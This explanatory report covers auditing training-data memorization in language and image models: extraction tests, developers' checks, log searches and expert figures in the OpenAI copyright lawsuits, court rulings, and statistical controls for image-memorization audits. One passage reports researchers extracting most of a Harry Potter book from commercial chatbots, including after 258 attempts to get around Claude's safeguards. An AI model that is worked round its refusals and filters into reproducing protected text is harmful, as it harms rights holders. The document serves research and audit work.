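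The study took more than 3,000 experiments and 394 days of GPU time, or about three hours per experiment. That makes it practical for an author to test one book on one downloadable model.

### Why an average says little about one book

Cooper and colleagues tested random passages from all of Books3 and found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of them, but the same model had memorized *1984* from beginning to end.

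If the books were all the same length, 0.6% of 200,000 books would equal 1,200 complete books. The model could have memorized 1,200 books in full and nothing from the rest, or a page or two of every book. The average would be the same either way, but an author whose book was among the 1,200 would be in a very different position.

A random sample is also unlikely to include the work in question. If 10,000 passages are drawn from 200,000 books, any particular book has a 95% chance of not being tested. Enlarging the sample makes the average more precise, but examining each book closely would take tens of millions of passages. Defendants in copyright cases have used low averages to describe memorization as a rare bug.

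### Counting near-exact copies

The tests described so far require the model to reproduce a suffix exactly, so they miss near-verbatim copies. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues give an example in *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim*. The usual test counts Llama 1 13B's greedy continuation of a passage in *The Great Gatsby* as a failure to reproduce the passage, because it ends with an ellipsis instead of a full stop, even though the rest is correct.

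Sampling would produce that version 14.8% of the time, the exact original 14.3% of the time, and a third version with two small edits 6.7% of the time. One of these three would therefore appear in more than a third of attempts. The auditor wants the total probability of all near-exact copies, including the original, but there are too many to check. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to change up to two tokens in a 50-token suffix.

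The auditor could instead sample continuations and count the near-exact ones. If their total probability is 1%, the auditor needs about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A reliable estimate of a probability of 0.1% takes about 100,000 samples, and the auditor would have to repeat this for every passage.

In their 2026 work on near-verbatim extraction, Cooper and colleagues found a cheaper way, which they call *decoding-constrained beam search*. It relies on the fact that if a model has memorized a passage, the passage and its close variants should be among the most probable continuations. The search keeps 20 partial continuations at a time:

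1. Give the model the prefix and find the 40 most probable next tokens, with their probabilities scaled to add to 1 as in top-40 sampling. Keep the best 20 as the first partial continuations.
2. Extend each of the 20 with its own 40 most probable next tokens. This makes 800 candidates.
3. Multiply the probabilities along each candidate, keep the 20 with the highest totals and discard the rest.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the continuations are 50 tokens long. After the last extension, keep all 800.
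5. Compare each of the 800 with the true suffix, and select those within five edits of it.
6. Add up the probabilities of the selected continuations.

The sum is a guaranteed minimum for the total probability of near-exact copies. The search calculates each continuation's probability exactly and never counts the same one twice, but it may discard some near-exact copies along the way. It takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. For the *Gatsby* passage above, the search found that near-exact copies have a total probability of at least 71.6%, five times the probability of the exact original.

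The search seldom loses a memorized passage because such a passage mostly follows the model's first choice of token. Any other token has a probability of at most one half, so ten of them would bring the probability of the whole continuation below 0.1%. A 50-token continuation above that threshold must therefore follow the first choice on at least 41 tokens, which keeps it near the top of the ranking for most of its length.

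A variant of the method saves more time by comparing each partial continuation with the true suffix during the search. The program drops a candidate as soon as it can no longer finish within five edits of the true suffix, and uses the space for another. For passages the model hasn't memorized, the search often runs out of candidates and stops early.

Cooper and colleagues used the basic method on OLMo 2 32B with the 10,000 Wikipedia passages mentioned earlier. The table shows how many they extracted under each combination of rules:

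| | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Total probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The usual test found fewer than a quarter as many passages as the new one. The rates stayed close to zero on Wikipedia articles too new to be in the training data, so the extra passages the new test found are very unlikely to be guesses.

Larger models had more copies that an exact-match test would miss. In *The Great Gatsby*, allowing five edits added 76 passages to the count for Llama 2 7B and 1,606 for Llama 2 70B, which brought the larger model's total to 4,324. Under top-40 sampling, the larger model had zero probability of producing 1,289 of those 1,606 passages exactly. On average, it would produce a near-exact copy of one of the 1,606 about once in every 12 attempts.

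Many of the edits are trivial. One passage differed from the original only by a space after a dash, and the model would produce that version more than three quarters of the time. Cooper and colleagues suggest that some variants may come from other editions of the novel in the training data. If so, the model may have copied text from one of those editions exactly, and the test would have missed the copy because it compared the output with a different edition.

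### Developers' own checks

Developers have begun to publish memorization tests along with their models and data. Two tests from 2026 used methods quite different from those above, and their conclusions were reassuring.

Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026), in *TildeOpen LLM*, describe a 30-billion-parameter model that the Latvian company Tilde trained for 34 European languages. They gave the model the first half of each of 965 documents from the last part of its training data and compared its continuation with the actual second half. They measured the similarity with word-level edit distance and ChrF++, a machine translation score based on how many short runs of characters and words two texts share.

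The continuations mostly differed from the originals. The team looked more closely at the 51 cases where ChrF++ was above 45 out of 100. Of these, 23 were translation documents, 13 were computer code and 6 were mathematics. The others included an Estonian medical text that occurred several times in the training data, and English and French web pages whose boilerplate the model had copied word for word. The team concluded that the risk of verbatim reproduction is low.

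The second check concerns AMALIA, a 9-billion-parameter model for European Portuguese. Its developers built it by further training an existing model, EuroLLM, on an early version of a new collection of Portuguese web pages. In *Fine PT-PT Web*, Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues (2026) describe the collection and test whether models memorized it. They cut documents in half, gave each model 1,000 first halves as prompts, and had it continue each one by greedy decoding. Then they counted how many words matched the original before the first difference.

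AMALIA matched 0.70 words on average, and at most six words in 99% of cases. EuroLLM also averaged 0.70, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.62, and OLMo 2 7B, trained mainly on English, averaged 0.45. Vinagre and colleagues concluded that memorization was minimal and that AMALIA's extra training hadn't noticeably increased it.

Both checks show that the models rarely recite the second half of a document when given the first. The Portuguese comparison supports the claim about AMALIA's extra training, since EuroLLM scored almost the same without that training. But EuroLLM may have trained on some of the same web pages from other sources, so a similar score doesn't show that either model has memorized little. AMALIA also trained on an early version of the collection, which may have lacked some of the test documents.

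The measures could easily have missed shorter copies. If a model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly and then diverged, the usual extraction test would count that as a copy. But those 50 tokens are only 2.5% of a 2,000-token continuation, so they would barely affect a similarity score for the whole document, such as the one in the TildeOpen check. The Portuguese word count would catch that copy because the match starts at the first word. It would miss a copy that began with one wrong word, even if the next 500 were correct. The longest match for AMALIA was 26 words, about the same number of words as in the average 50-token suffix in Carlini and colleagues' tests.

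The TildeOpen check also didn't include a comparison with documents the model had never seen, so nobody can tell how many of the 965 documents a model could complete well enough to be flagged without having memorized them. Code and translations are partly predictable from their first halves, as the team pointed out, so some of the 51 flagged documents may not have been memorized. The threshold of 45 comes from judging translations and has no established connection with copying.

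The TildeOpen team had tried to prevent memorization by training the model on each document at most 2.5 times on average. The Estonian medical text still occurred at least five times, three in the Estonian data and two in the translation data. Such a limit works only if the developer recognizes the copies as the same document.

Finally, both samples were small compared with the training data. Even if a test of 1,000 random documents found no copies, the true rate could be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level. In the Portuguese collection of 24.6 million documents, that would be about 74,000.

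## Searching records of ordinary use, and how courts use the results

Few people ask a chatbot to finish a document they already have. An auditor can find out how often users receive copies without trying to by searching the chatbot's replies in real conversations for existing text.

Some matches in such a search don't come from memorization. A user may have pasted in an article and asked for corrections, or the chatbot may have looked the article up on the web. The auditor has to identify both kinds of match before counting copies.

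### What ordinary prompts bring out

In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024), Aerni, Rando and colleagues gave 3,696 ordinary prompts, such as a request for a travel blog post about Rwanda, to 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. The companies keep their training data secret, so the researchers searched for the replies in 10 terabytes of web text from before April 2022 instead.

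Text in a reply counted as reproduced if it was part of a run of at least 50 consecutive characters that also appeared in the web text, excluding anything the reply shared with the prompt. On average, 7% to 15% of a reply was reproduced, depending on the model. The average was over 27% for replies to encyclopedia-style prompts and lowest for creative writing.

Fifty characters is only eight or nine words, so many of these matches are stock phrases. Longer matches were much rarer. About 2.5% of replies contained a match of 100 characters, and about one in 10,000 contained a match of 1,000.

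Aerni and colleagues used two comparisons to separate memorization from chance. They first ran the same search on stories, explanations and film reviews that people had posted after the models' training ended. The median human text had no overlap, while the medians for the models went as high as 7.5%. The average for human film reviews was also above 7%, but this was because some reviewers had plagiarized. They then asked the models for news articles about real events. Articles about events before the end of training had almost twice as much overlap as articles about later events.

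The researchers also searched about 73,000 real conversations from two public collections and found similar rates. Barmina and colleagues later searched open models' actual training data and found a comparable result. With ordinary prompts, the longest match averaged very roughly 40 to 70 characters.

### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The largest known search of this kind took place for a lawsuit. The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. In April 2025 a dozen similar cases went to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan (Hendrix 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The news plaintiffs are the Times, the publishers of the *Daily News* and seven other newspapers, Ziff Davis, the Center for Investigative Reporting (CIR) and The Intercept.

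The publishers asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations but eventually accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million. In September 2026, both sides asked Judge Stein to decide the main questions without a trial. OpenAI reported in its *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) that its expert had searched the 20 million conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 instances of verbatim text, a rate of 0.00012%.

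The publishers' own experts also found very low rates, according to OpenAI: 0.00011% for the Times and the *Daily News* group, 0.00002% for Ziff Davis, 0.000008% for CIR and 0.000002% for The Intercept. The Intercept's figure can't be a share of 20 million conversations, because even one instance in 20 million would be 0.000005%. Its expert must have searched a larger sample or counted individual replies.

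In a separate brief against the book authors, OpenAI (2026) said that its expert had searched the same conversations for 212 books and found 14 instances, a rate of 0.00007%. Twelve were 32 words or fewer, and the other two were 67 and 122 words. By OpenAI's account, the book authors found 31 instances in 108 million conversations.

Both sides also tried to make the models produce copies. OpenAI's expert sent prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles and got no copies in more than 68,000 replies. He then used more than 9,400 prompts designed to extract text from 19 articles and recovered an average of 2.3% of their content.

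The publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts, some of them on models and settings that ordinary ChatGPT users can't access. OpenAI reports that the experts recovered parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles, and on average less than 4.4% of each of those articles. The authors' expert used 5.3 million prompts, and the longest continuous passage he obtained was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*.

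### Why the figures can all be right

These percentages measure different things because they have different denominators. All of them come from OpenAI's briefs, including the percentages that describe the other side's work.

| Whose expert | What the expert counted | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's | Verbatim passages from news articles | 20 million conversations | 0.00012% |
| OpenAI's | Verbatim or near-verbatim passages from books | 20 million conversations | 0.00007% |
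| Authors' | Passages from books | 108 million conversations | 0.00003% |
| Publishers' | Articles partly reproduced under targeted prompting | Articles in the suit from the Times, the *Daily News* group and Ziff Davis | Under 2.6% |
| Publishers' | Text recovered from each of those articles | Length of the article | Under 4.4% on average |
| Authors' | Longest passage recovered from *A Game of Thrones* | Length of the book | 0.62% |

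The same model can have very different copying rates, depending on what is counted. Suppose a newspaper sues over 1,000 articles of 1,000 words each, and its expert recovers 40 words from each of 25 articles. That is 2.5% of the articles, 4% of each of those articles, and 0.1% of all the words. If ten of 20 million user conversations happen to include one of those passages, the rate per conversation is 0.00005%.

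A small percentage can also amount to a large number of articles or conversations. The Times alone is suing over 6,030,928 articles, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, and 2.6% of them would be about 157,000. OpenAI gives 2.6% as an upper limit for three groups of plaintiffs together, so the number for the Times may be quite different. Similarly, at a rate of 24 instances in 20 million conversations, a billion conversations would contain 1,200.

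The rate per conversation also depends on what people use ChatGPT for. Most users aren't asking about these publishers' articles, so most conversations had little chance of producing a copy. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) said the publishers had expected only 0.001% to 0.006% of the sample to contain relevant material. That would be 200 to 1,200 conversations. If the estimate was right and all 24 instances were among them, 2% to 12% of the relevant conversations contained a verbatim passage. The estimate was made before anyone had searched the sample, so this range is only a rough indication of how much the rate depends on which conversations are counted.

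None of these figures measures ChatGPT's overall rate of copying, because the experts searched only for works in the lawsuits. A conversation that reproduced another newspaper's article would count as containing no copy. Aerni and colleagues found much higher percentages because they searched for any web text and counted much shorter matches.

### What the search can miss

Like any search for exact wording, a log search can miss paraphrases, edited copies and short passages. It can also miss an exact copy if someone has edited the log. For example, redacting a name in the middle of a copied sentence splits the match in two. OpenAI removed personal details from the 20 million conversations before handing them over, and its software at first made more than 19 billion redactions, nearly a thousand per conversation.

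The magistrate judge, Ona Wang, called that version "unusable". OpenAI produced a less redacted one in January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. In a motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) said the redactions still hid some of their names and web domains, which made their searches harder.

More seriously, the publishers allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued, and kept deleting them after Judge Wang ordered it to stop in May 2025. They say OpenAI had to replace about 10% of the conversations chosen for the sample, half because it had deleted them and the rest because of processing errors. They also allege that it destroyed nearly all records of use through its API, the interface for software developers.

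The missing conversations may differ from the rest, which could skew the expected rate, whereas random deletions would only make the sample smaller. Some users had deleted their conversations or used ChatGPT's temporary mode, and people trying to get around a paywall might be especially likely to do so. The publishers say the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had searched the web.

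The plaintiffs have asked Judge Stein to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to treat it as established that ChatGPT's logs contain "substantial and systematic" copying of their work. The second request goes well beyond correcting the sample, because the missing records justify doubt about the 0.00012% figure but don't show that the true rate was high.

Safeguards also keep copies out of the logs. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and screens replies as the model writes them. The screen uses a *Bloom filter*, a compact data structure that quickly checks whether a passage is probably on a list. The list holds training passages that OpenAI's tests found more prone to regurgitation. If the filter stops a passage, a search of what users received won't find it, even though the model has memorized it.

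One way to measure the filter's effect is to search conversations from before OpenAI introduced it. In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million such records, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The authors found only 31 instances in 108 million conversations, which are probably these 88 million plus the original 20 million. If so, the filter alone doesn't explain the low rates. Ordinary users seldom supply the long openings that bring out memorized text, and the models may already have refused some requests.

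Targeted tests can extract memorized text that may never appear in ordinary logs. *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026) describes a January 2026 study in which Stanford researchers extracted books from four commercial chatbots. They recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet after 258 attempts to get around its safeguards. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% without any such attempts. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 stopped at about 4% after 5,179 attempts.

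### Text that came from the web

A log search can also overcount memorized text. Since early 2023, ChatGPT has been able to look up web pages while answering. If it quotes an article it has just retrieved, the reply can look exactly like regurgitation, even if the model never trained on that article.

An auditor should therefore separate conversations that used web search from those that didn't. If the log doesn't record this, the publication date can help, because a model can't have memorized an article that appeared after its training ended. For older articles, the auditor can repeat the prompt with web search turned off. If the model still produces the passage, it has probably memorized it, but a failure to produce it is only weak evidence against memorization, since another attempt might succeed.

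The publishers object to both kinds of copying, but the 88 million older records can help measure only memorization because they contain no web searches. For evidence of how often ChatGPT copied from live pages, the publishers depend mainly on the 20 million conversations, whose selection they dispute.

### What the New York court has to decide

Judge Stein had not ruled on these motions by November 11, 2026, when Hendrix reported that the judge would take up the question soon. The main issue is *fair use*, an American rule that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original.

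OpenAI uses the low rates to argue that ChatGPT doesn't replace the articles or books. It compares the publishers' 4.4% with the Google Books case, in which researchers for the authors recovered 16% of a book from Google's search results and Google still won. The comparison leaves out how much effort it took to recover the text and how many people received it, both of which matter if the question is lost sales.

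The plaintiffs' case doesn't depend on how often ChatGPT repeats their work. The Class Plaintiffs (2026), who represent the authors, argue that OpenAI infringed by downloading pirated books and by copying them for training. They also argue that the models harm the market by producing competing books, which need not contain any copied sentences. The publishers similarly object to copying at several stages. PPC Land reports that they have so far asked for judgment on ChatGPT-style outputs only against Microsoft, and are waiting for the sanctions decision before asking for it against OpenAI.

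The publishers had to choose their own matching rule to show that OpenAI copied particular articles for training. The Times and the *Daily News* group seek judgment without a trial only for articles that share a run of 16 words with OpenAI's copy and have 80% of their three-word sequences in it. They would leave weaker matches to a jury. The rule tests whether an article was in the training data, not whether a model memorized it.

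A legal claim over outputs doesn't always require an exact match. *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, describes a dispute over ChatGPT's summaries of novels and its outlines for sequels. Judge Stein had already held that some summaries of news articles were not similar enough to infringe, but he allowed the authors' claim to proceed. Copyright doesn't protect facts, but a detailed summary of a novel may reproduce its characters and plot, which a search for verbatim text would miss.

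### How other courts have treated extraction

Two federal judges in California ruled on training with books in June 2025. In the case against Meta, the plaintiffs' expert could get Llama to reproduce no more than 50 words from any of their books, and the judge gave this little weight as evidence of market harm. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues had also found almost no memorization of *Sandman Slim*, by the lead plaintiff, Richard Kadrey. But they found that one Llama model had memorized nearly all of *Harry Potter*, so Meta might have fared worse if J.K. Rowling had been the plaintiff.

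In the case against Anthropic, the authors didn't claim that Claude had given users copies of their books. The judge held that training was fair use, but that downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not. Neither judge had to decide what would follow if a chatbot regularly gave whole books to its users.

A German court gave extraction a much larger role. GEMA, which manages music rights, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple requests. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court compared the outputs with the lyrics used in training and concluded that the texts were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It held that the models contained reproductions of the lyrics and that the outputs infringed too. OpenAI could still appeal when the court issued the judgment.

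The Munich judges reasoned much as a retrieval auditor would. They were deciding whether these nine texts were in the model, so they didn't need to know how often ordinary users asked for lyrics or how often the model output them.

A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached a different conclusion about Stable Diffusion. Getty Images had dropped its claims over training, for lack of evidence that the training took place in Britain, and its copyright claims over outputs, after Stability AI blocked the relevant prompts. The court still had to decide whether the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported into Britain. The judge ruled that it wasn't, because its parameters neither stored nor reproduced Getty's photographs.

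Getty won a narrow part of its trademark claim, over early versions of the model that had generated its watermark. In December 2025, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on whether the model was an infringing copy.

The two European rulings applied different laws to different evidence. GEMA presented near-exact copies of the nine works in dispute, whereas Getty, in London, no longer had a copyright claim over any output. The Getty ruling therefore doesn't establish that image generators never contain copies. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* had already reported that Stable Diffusion had copied 94 training images.

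### When a model counts as a copy

American law defines a copy as a physical object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, with a machine if necessary. A DVD is a copy of a film even though nobody can see the film by looking at the disc. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model is likewise a copy of any work it has memorized. On their view, a refusal or filter may keep users from getting the text, but the copy is still in the parameters.

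Lemley and Cooper argue for a narrower rule, under which a model holds a legal copy of a work only if extracting the work is straightforward. (Cooper is an author of both papers.) One reason for such a limit is that a language model gives some probability to a vast number of texts, so with unlimited attempts it could produce passages it had never trained on. The mere possibility of generating a passage therefore can't be enough to make the model a copy.

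Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition doesn't have that consequence, since it covers only texts the model has learned from its training data. They disagree with Lemley and Cooper about passages that a model has memorized but would rarely generate. By Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues' test, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized most of *The Da Vinci Code*, but even after many attempts, only a small part of the novel was nearly certain to come out word for word. Cooper and Grimmelmann would treat all the memorized text as copied. Under Lemley and Cooper's narrower rule, a court would first have to decide how many attempts still count as straightforward, and whether the person making them may already have the book.

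## Using controls to measure error

A count of copies can be wrong because some matches are chance resemblances, or because the sample happened to contain unusually many or few copies. Controls show how many matches to expect without memorization, and confidence intervals show how much the count could vary by chance from sample to sample.

### Why a score needs a null distribution

Suppose a picture from Stable Diffusion has an SSCD similarity of 0.2 to a training photograph. That is well below the common threshold of 0.5, but the score alone doesn't show whether the model has memorized the photograph. A score of 0.2 is good evidence of memorization if pictures made from other captions usually score 0.06 against their own training photographs and hardly ever reach 0.2, but it is almost no evidence if a third of them reach 0.2.

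The auditor needs the *null distribution*, the spread of scores to expect when the model has memorized nothing. With it, the auditor can convert a score into a *p-value*, the probability of a score at least that high without memorization. Labelling pairs by hand can't replace this step, because people who can see that two pictures match still can't tell how often such matches occur by chance.

In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) describe one way to build a null distribution for a whole model and another for single images. They also measure how inaccurate some more obvious methods are.

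### Testing a whole model by swapping labels

The test for a whole model needs held-out images, which come from the same source as the training images but played no part in training. It works like this:

1. Take equal numbers of training images and held-out images.
2. Count the generated images that nearly match a training image, and subtract the number that nearly match a held-out image.
3. Mix the two sets of real images, label a random half "training" and the other half "held-out", and calculate the difference again.
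4. Repeat the third step 199 times.
5. Count the shuffles that gave a difference at least as large as the original one, add 1, and divide by 200. The result is the p-value.

If a model has memorized nothing, its outputs should be about as similar to the held-out images as to the training images, so the difference under the true labels should be much like the differences under shuffled labels. If all 199 shuffles give a smaller difference, the p-value is 1/200, or 0.005. The calculation is exact for any measure of similarity, as long as the held-out images were randomly selected from the same pool as the training images.

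Majhi and Bagchi tried the test on 29 small image generators, most of them trained on parts of CIFAR-10. They counted an output as a near match if its distance from a real image was less than a quarter of the typical distance between neighbouring real images. They set aside one borderline model. The test detected all four generators that copied heavily and gave no false alarms on the 24 that copied almost nothing. When the researchers replaced 10 of a non-copying model's 500 outputs with slightly noisy copies, the test detected them in every repetition.

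They recommend a more elaborate geometric measure, which depends less on the exact cutoff, but the simple count avoided false alarms at least as well.

The choice of measure affects what a low p-value means. Replacing the count with the share of outputs whose nearest real image was a training image led the test to reject 7 of the 24 non-copying generators. The outputs did lie slightly closer to the training images, so those rejections were correct, but the seven models had only overfitted and none had reproduced a picture to any real extent. To test for copying, the auditor has to count only very close matches.

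An older test, which Meehan and colleagues proposed in 2020, checks whether generated images lie closer to the training images than held-out images do. Majhi and Bagchi use an artificial example to show how it can fail. They drew "training" and "held-out" points from a bell curve in ten dimensions, then simulated a model that saw none of these points and drew its own from a narrower bell curve. The model's points lay near the centre, where most of the data is, so they were closer to the training points than the held-out points were. The older test therefore indicated copying with overwhelming confidence. The label swap gave a p-value of 0.91, because the model's points were just as close to the held-out points as to the training points. The older test also flagged ten of the 24 non-copying generators.

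The overlap between what two models memorize needs to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Two models trained on the same 200 photographs copied 128 and 130 of them, with 109 in common. Two random lists of those lengths would share about 128 × 130 / 200 = 83 photographs, so only the excess of 26 is evidence that some photographs are easier to memorize than others.

Stable Diffusion has no random held-out set, so the researchers instead used training images they assumed it had not memorized. The test detected copying every time. But one of their measures also found a difference when they tested pictures made from ordinary captions, which suggests the two sets of real images were not equivalent. The evidence from single images is therefore more convincing for this model.

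### Ranking one image against controls

A single suspected image has no second set to swap with, so the auditor ranks it against control images. Majhi and Bagchi used 61 images whose originals were still online, taken from MemBench, the collection of trigger prompts for Stable Diffusion. For each image, they generated one picture from each known trigger prompt, typically about 21 in total, and took the median SSCD similarity of those pictures to the original. For controls, they took 300 captions of heavily duplicated training images, generated 12 pictures from each caption, and took the median SSCD similarity of those pictures to the caption's own image.

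With *N* controls, the p-value of a suspected image is

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of controls that score at least as high}}{N+1}$$

If the suspected image is no different from the *N* controls, it is equally likely to take any of the *N* + 1 places in the ranking. With 300 controls, its chance of coming first is 1/301.

Testing many images produces false discoveries. If an auditor tests 10,000 images that the model has not memorized and reports every p-value below 0.05, about 500 will pass by chance. The *false-discovery rate* is the expected share of reported items that are false. The Benjamini-Hochberg rule keeps it to a chosen level, such as 5%:

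1. Sort the p-values of the *m* candidates from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the *k*th smallest with 0.05*k*/*m*.
3. Find the largest *k* whose p-value is no higher than this limit, and report the first *k* candidates.

A p-value cutoff of *t* lets through at most *mt* false candidates on average. If *k* candidates pass, at most about *mt*/*k* of them are false. Keeping that share below 5% requires a cutoff no higher than 0.05*k*/*m*.

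All the candidates share one set of controls, so their p-values aren't independent. If the controls happen to score low, every candidate looks more suspicious. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the rule still limits the false-discovery rate, because this kind of dependence moves the p-values in the same direction. But the limit holds on average over possible sets of controls, so the error rate can be higher with an unlucky set.

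At a 5% false-discovery rate, the audit certified 36 of the 61 images as memorized. About two of the 36 may be false positives, but the audit does not identify which. The 36 had a median score of 0.455, compared with 0.076 for the other 25 and 0.057 for the controls. As a group, the 25 scored higher than the controls, so the model may have memorized some of them weakly. A less cautious rule, which first estimates how many candidates are not memorized, certified 44.

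The researchers checked the procedure by treating 61 of the controls as suspects and ranking them against the other 239. They did this for 20,000 random splits, and the procedure certified a false suspect in only about two of them. Because many suspected images had more pictures than the controls did, the researchers also repeated the main test with at most 12 pictures per image, and still certified about 35 images.

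The groups still differ in how their originals were chosen. MemBench searched the web for pictures that matched the model's output, whereas each control's original came with its caption. Picking the best match from the whole web can raise a score even without memorization. That could hardly explain a median of 0.455, but it might matter for the lowest-scoring certified image, at 0.202. Running the same web search on the control pictures would show how much it raises scores.

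### How many controls an audit needs

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) points out that a p-value computed by ranking a score against *N* controls cannot be smaller than 1/(*N* + 1), however extreme the score. With too few controls, even a perfect copy may not get a p-value low enough for an auditor to certify it.

Majhi and Bagchi first used 61 controls, which made the smallest possible p-value 1/62, or 0.0161. With 61 candidates, the Benjamini-Hochberg limit for the *k*th smallest p-value is 0.05*k*/61, or about 0.00082*k*. The smallest possible p-value is above this limit at *k* = 19 (0.0156) but below it at *k* = 20 (0.0164), so the rule certifies either no images or at least 20. If 19 candidates were perfect copies and the other 42 looked like ordinary controls, it would certify none.

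The same calculation gives the minimum for other numbers of controls:

| Controls | Smallest possible p-value | Fewest images the rule can certify among 61 |
|---|---|---|
| 61 | 0.0161 | 20 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| 300 | 0.0033 | 5 |
| 1,219 | 0.0008 | 1 |

In the actual test, 32 candidates outscored all 61 controls, so the rule certified those 32. With 300 controls, it certified four more. Making more pictures from each control caption would not have lowered the smallest possible p-value, because each caption counts as one control however many pictures it has.

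To certify a single copy among *m* candidates at a 5% error rate, an auditor needs at least 20*m* − 1 controls, or 199,999 for 10,000 candidates. Auditors can reduce this number by narrowing the list of candidates, as long as they don't choose the candidates by the same scores they later test.

The number of pictures per image mattered less. With 300 controls, the audit certified about 31 images on average using one picture per image and about 37 using two, and making more pictures didn't increase the count. These numbers apply to heavily memorized images in one model, so a different audit might need more pictures.

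### Two control groups that give wrong answers

The natural way to test whether a model has memorized a photograph is to generate pictures from its caption and compare them with that photograph and with random ones. If the pictures resemble the photograph more than they resemble almost any of the random ones, the model seems to have memorized it.

Because a caption describes its photograph, pictures generated from "a lighthouse at dusk" will resemble the lighthouse photograph that carried this caption more than they resemble photographs of carpets or dogs, whether or not the model has memorized that photograph. When Majhi and Bagchi applied this test to 2,365 controls, it classified 596 of them, a quarter, as memorized, and all were false discoveries. The test should instead compare how closely lighthouse pictures match their own source with how closely carpet pictures match theirs.

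A less obvious mistake is to build the null distribution from single pictures. Suppose an auditor has one picture from each of many control captions. To imitate a suspected image with 21 pictures, the auditor repeatedly draws 21 scores at random from this pool and takes their median. These medians vary far too little because each one mixes many captions. Similarly, average height varies less between groups of 21 random strangers than between families, so comparing a family with such groups is a poor way to judge whether it is unusually tall.

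Scores from mixed captions had a standard deviation of 0.016, compared with 0.050 for scores from real control captions. With the narrower null distribution, the audit certified 47 images instead of 36.

### Typical copies, occasional copies and templates

The median score detects images that the model copies most of the time. MemBench's own rule flags an image if even one picture scores above 0.5, so it also detects occasional copies. It flagged 39 of the 61 images, including nine that the audit had not certified, and missed six that the audit had certified.

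An auditor who uses the maximum score should compare it with the maximum from the same number of attempts on controls, because more attempts give more chances of a high score. Majhi and Bagchi compared the highest score among 12 pictures generated for each suspected image with the highest among 12 generated for each control. This test certified about 46 images, including most of the nine that only MemBench's rule had flagged. Auditors should use the maximum with matching controls to test whether a model ever copies an image, and the median to test whether it usually does.

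The auditor must also compare the output with the right item. Majhi and Bagchi tested Stable Diffusion 2 on 197 prompts known to trigger copies, using captions to find each prompt's original. The audit certified none of the 164 originals. Of the 1,576 generated pictures, 1,184 had a similarity above 0.5 to some image on the list, but only 40 were that similar to the image matched with their prompt.

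This happened because the model had reproduced a template. Most of the originals were photographs of flooring, including 65 of the same room with different floors, and the model generated the room without the floor that went with the caption. When the researchers compared each output with the whole list, 189 of the 197 prompts passed. They don't claim a reliable error rate for this version, because the controls were general captions and a flooring caption might score higher without memorization. But the triggers had a median score of 0.72, and no control scored above 0.16.

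### Scoring attempts to stop the copying

Developers can try to stop a model from copying by altering the prompt or the way the model reads it. Majhi and Bagchi tested several such fixes. A fix may change ordinary pictures too, so they applied each one to the controls as well:

| Fix | Images certified | Images flagged by MemBench's rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 39 |
| Insert four random tokens in the prompt | 11 | 22 |
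| Insert four random numbers in the prompt | 10 | 22 |
| Shift the model's attention away from trigger words | 6 | 17 |
| Adjust the numbers that represent the prompt | 0 | 21 |
| The same, with a stricter target | 0 | 9 |

Most of the fixes seem to remove about half of the copying by MemBench's rule, but they remove between two thirds and all of it by the audit's. The results differ because images that had typically been copied were copied only occasionally after the fixes. For example, the audit certified nothing after the first prompt adjustment, but 21 images still produced at least one close match, typically in about 8% of their pictures. A developer who reported only the audit's zero would leave out copies that some users would still receive.

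Losing certification doesn't prove that copying has decreased, since a score can fall just below the cutoff, so the researchers compared the scores directly. Under every fix, the median score fell for all 36 certified images. The typical drop was at least 0.26, while the typical control's score changed by less than 0.01.

Majhi and Bagchi list several limits to their method. The auditor needs the training images and a list of candidates, so the result is only a minimum estimate of what the model has memorized. The single-image test has been tried on one benchmark of 61 images and a few related versions of Stable Diffusion. The whole-model test is exact only with a random held-out set, which few outside auditors will have.

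### Comparing a model with one that never saw the text

With text, auditors can often compare two models on the same passage, as Carlini and colleagues did with GPT-Neo and GPT-2. The ideal control is a *counterfactual model*, trained in the same way but without the passage. GPT-2 only roughly approximated one.

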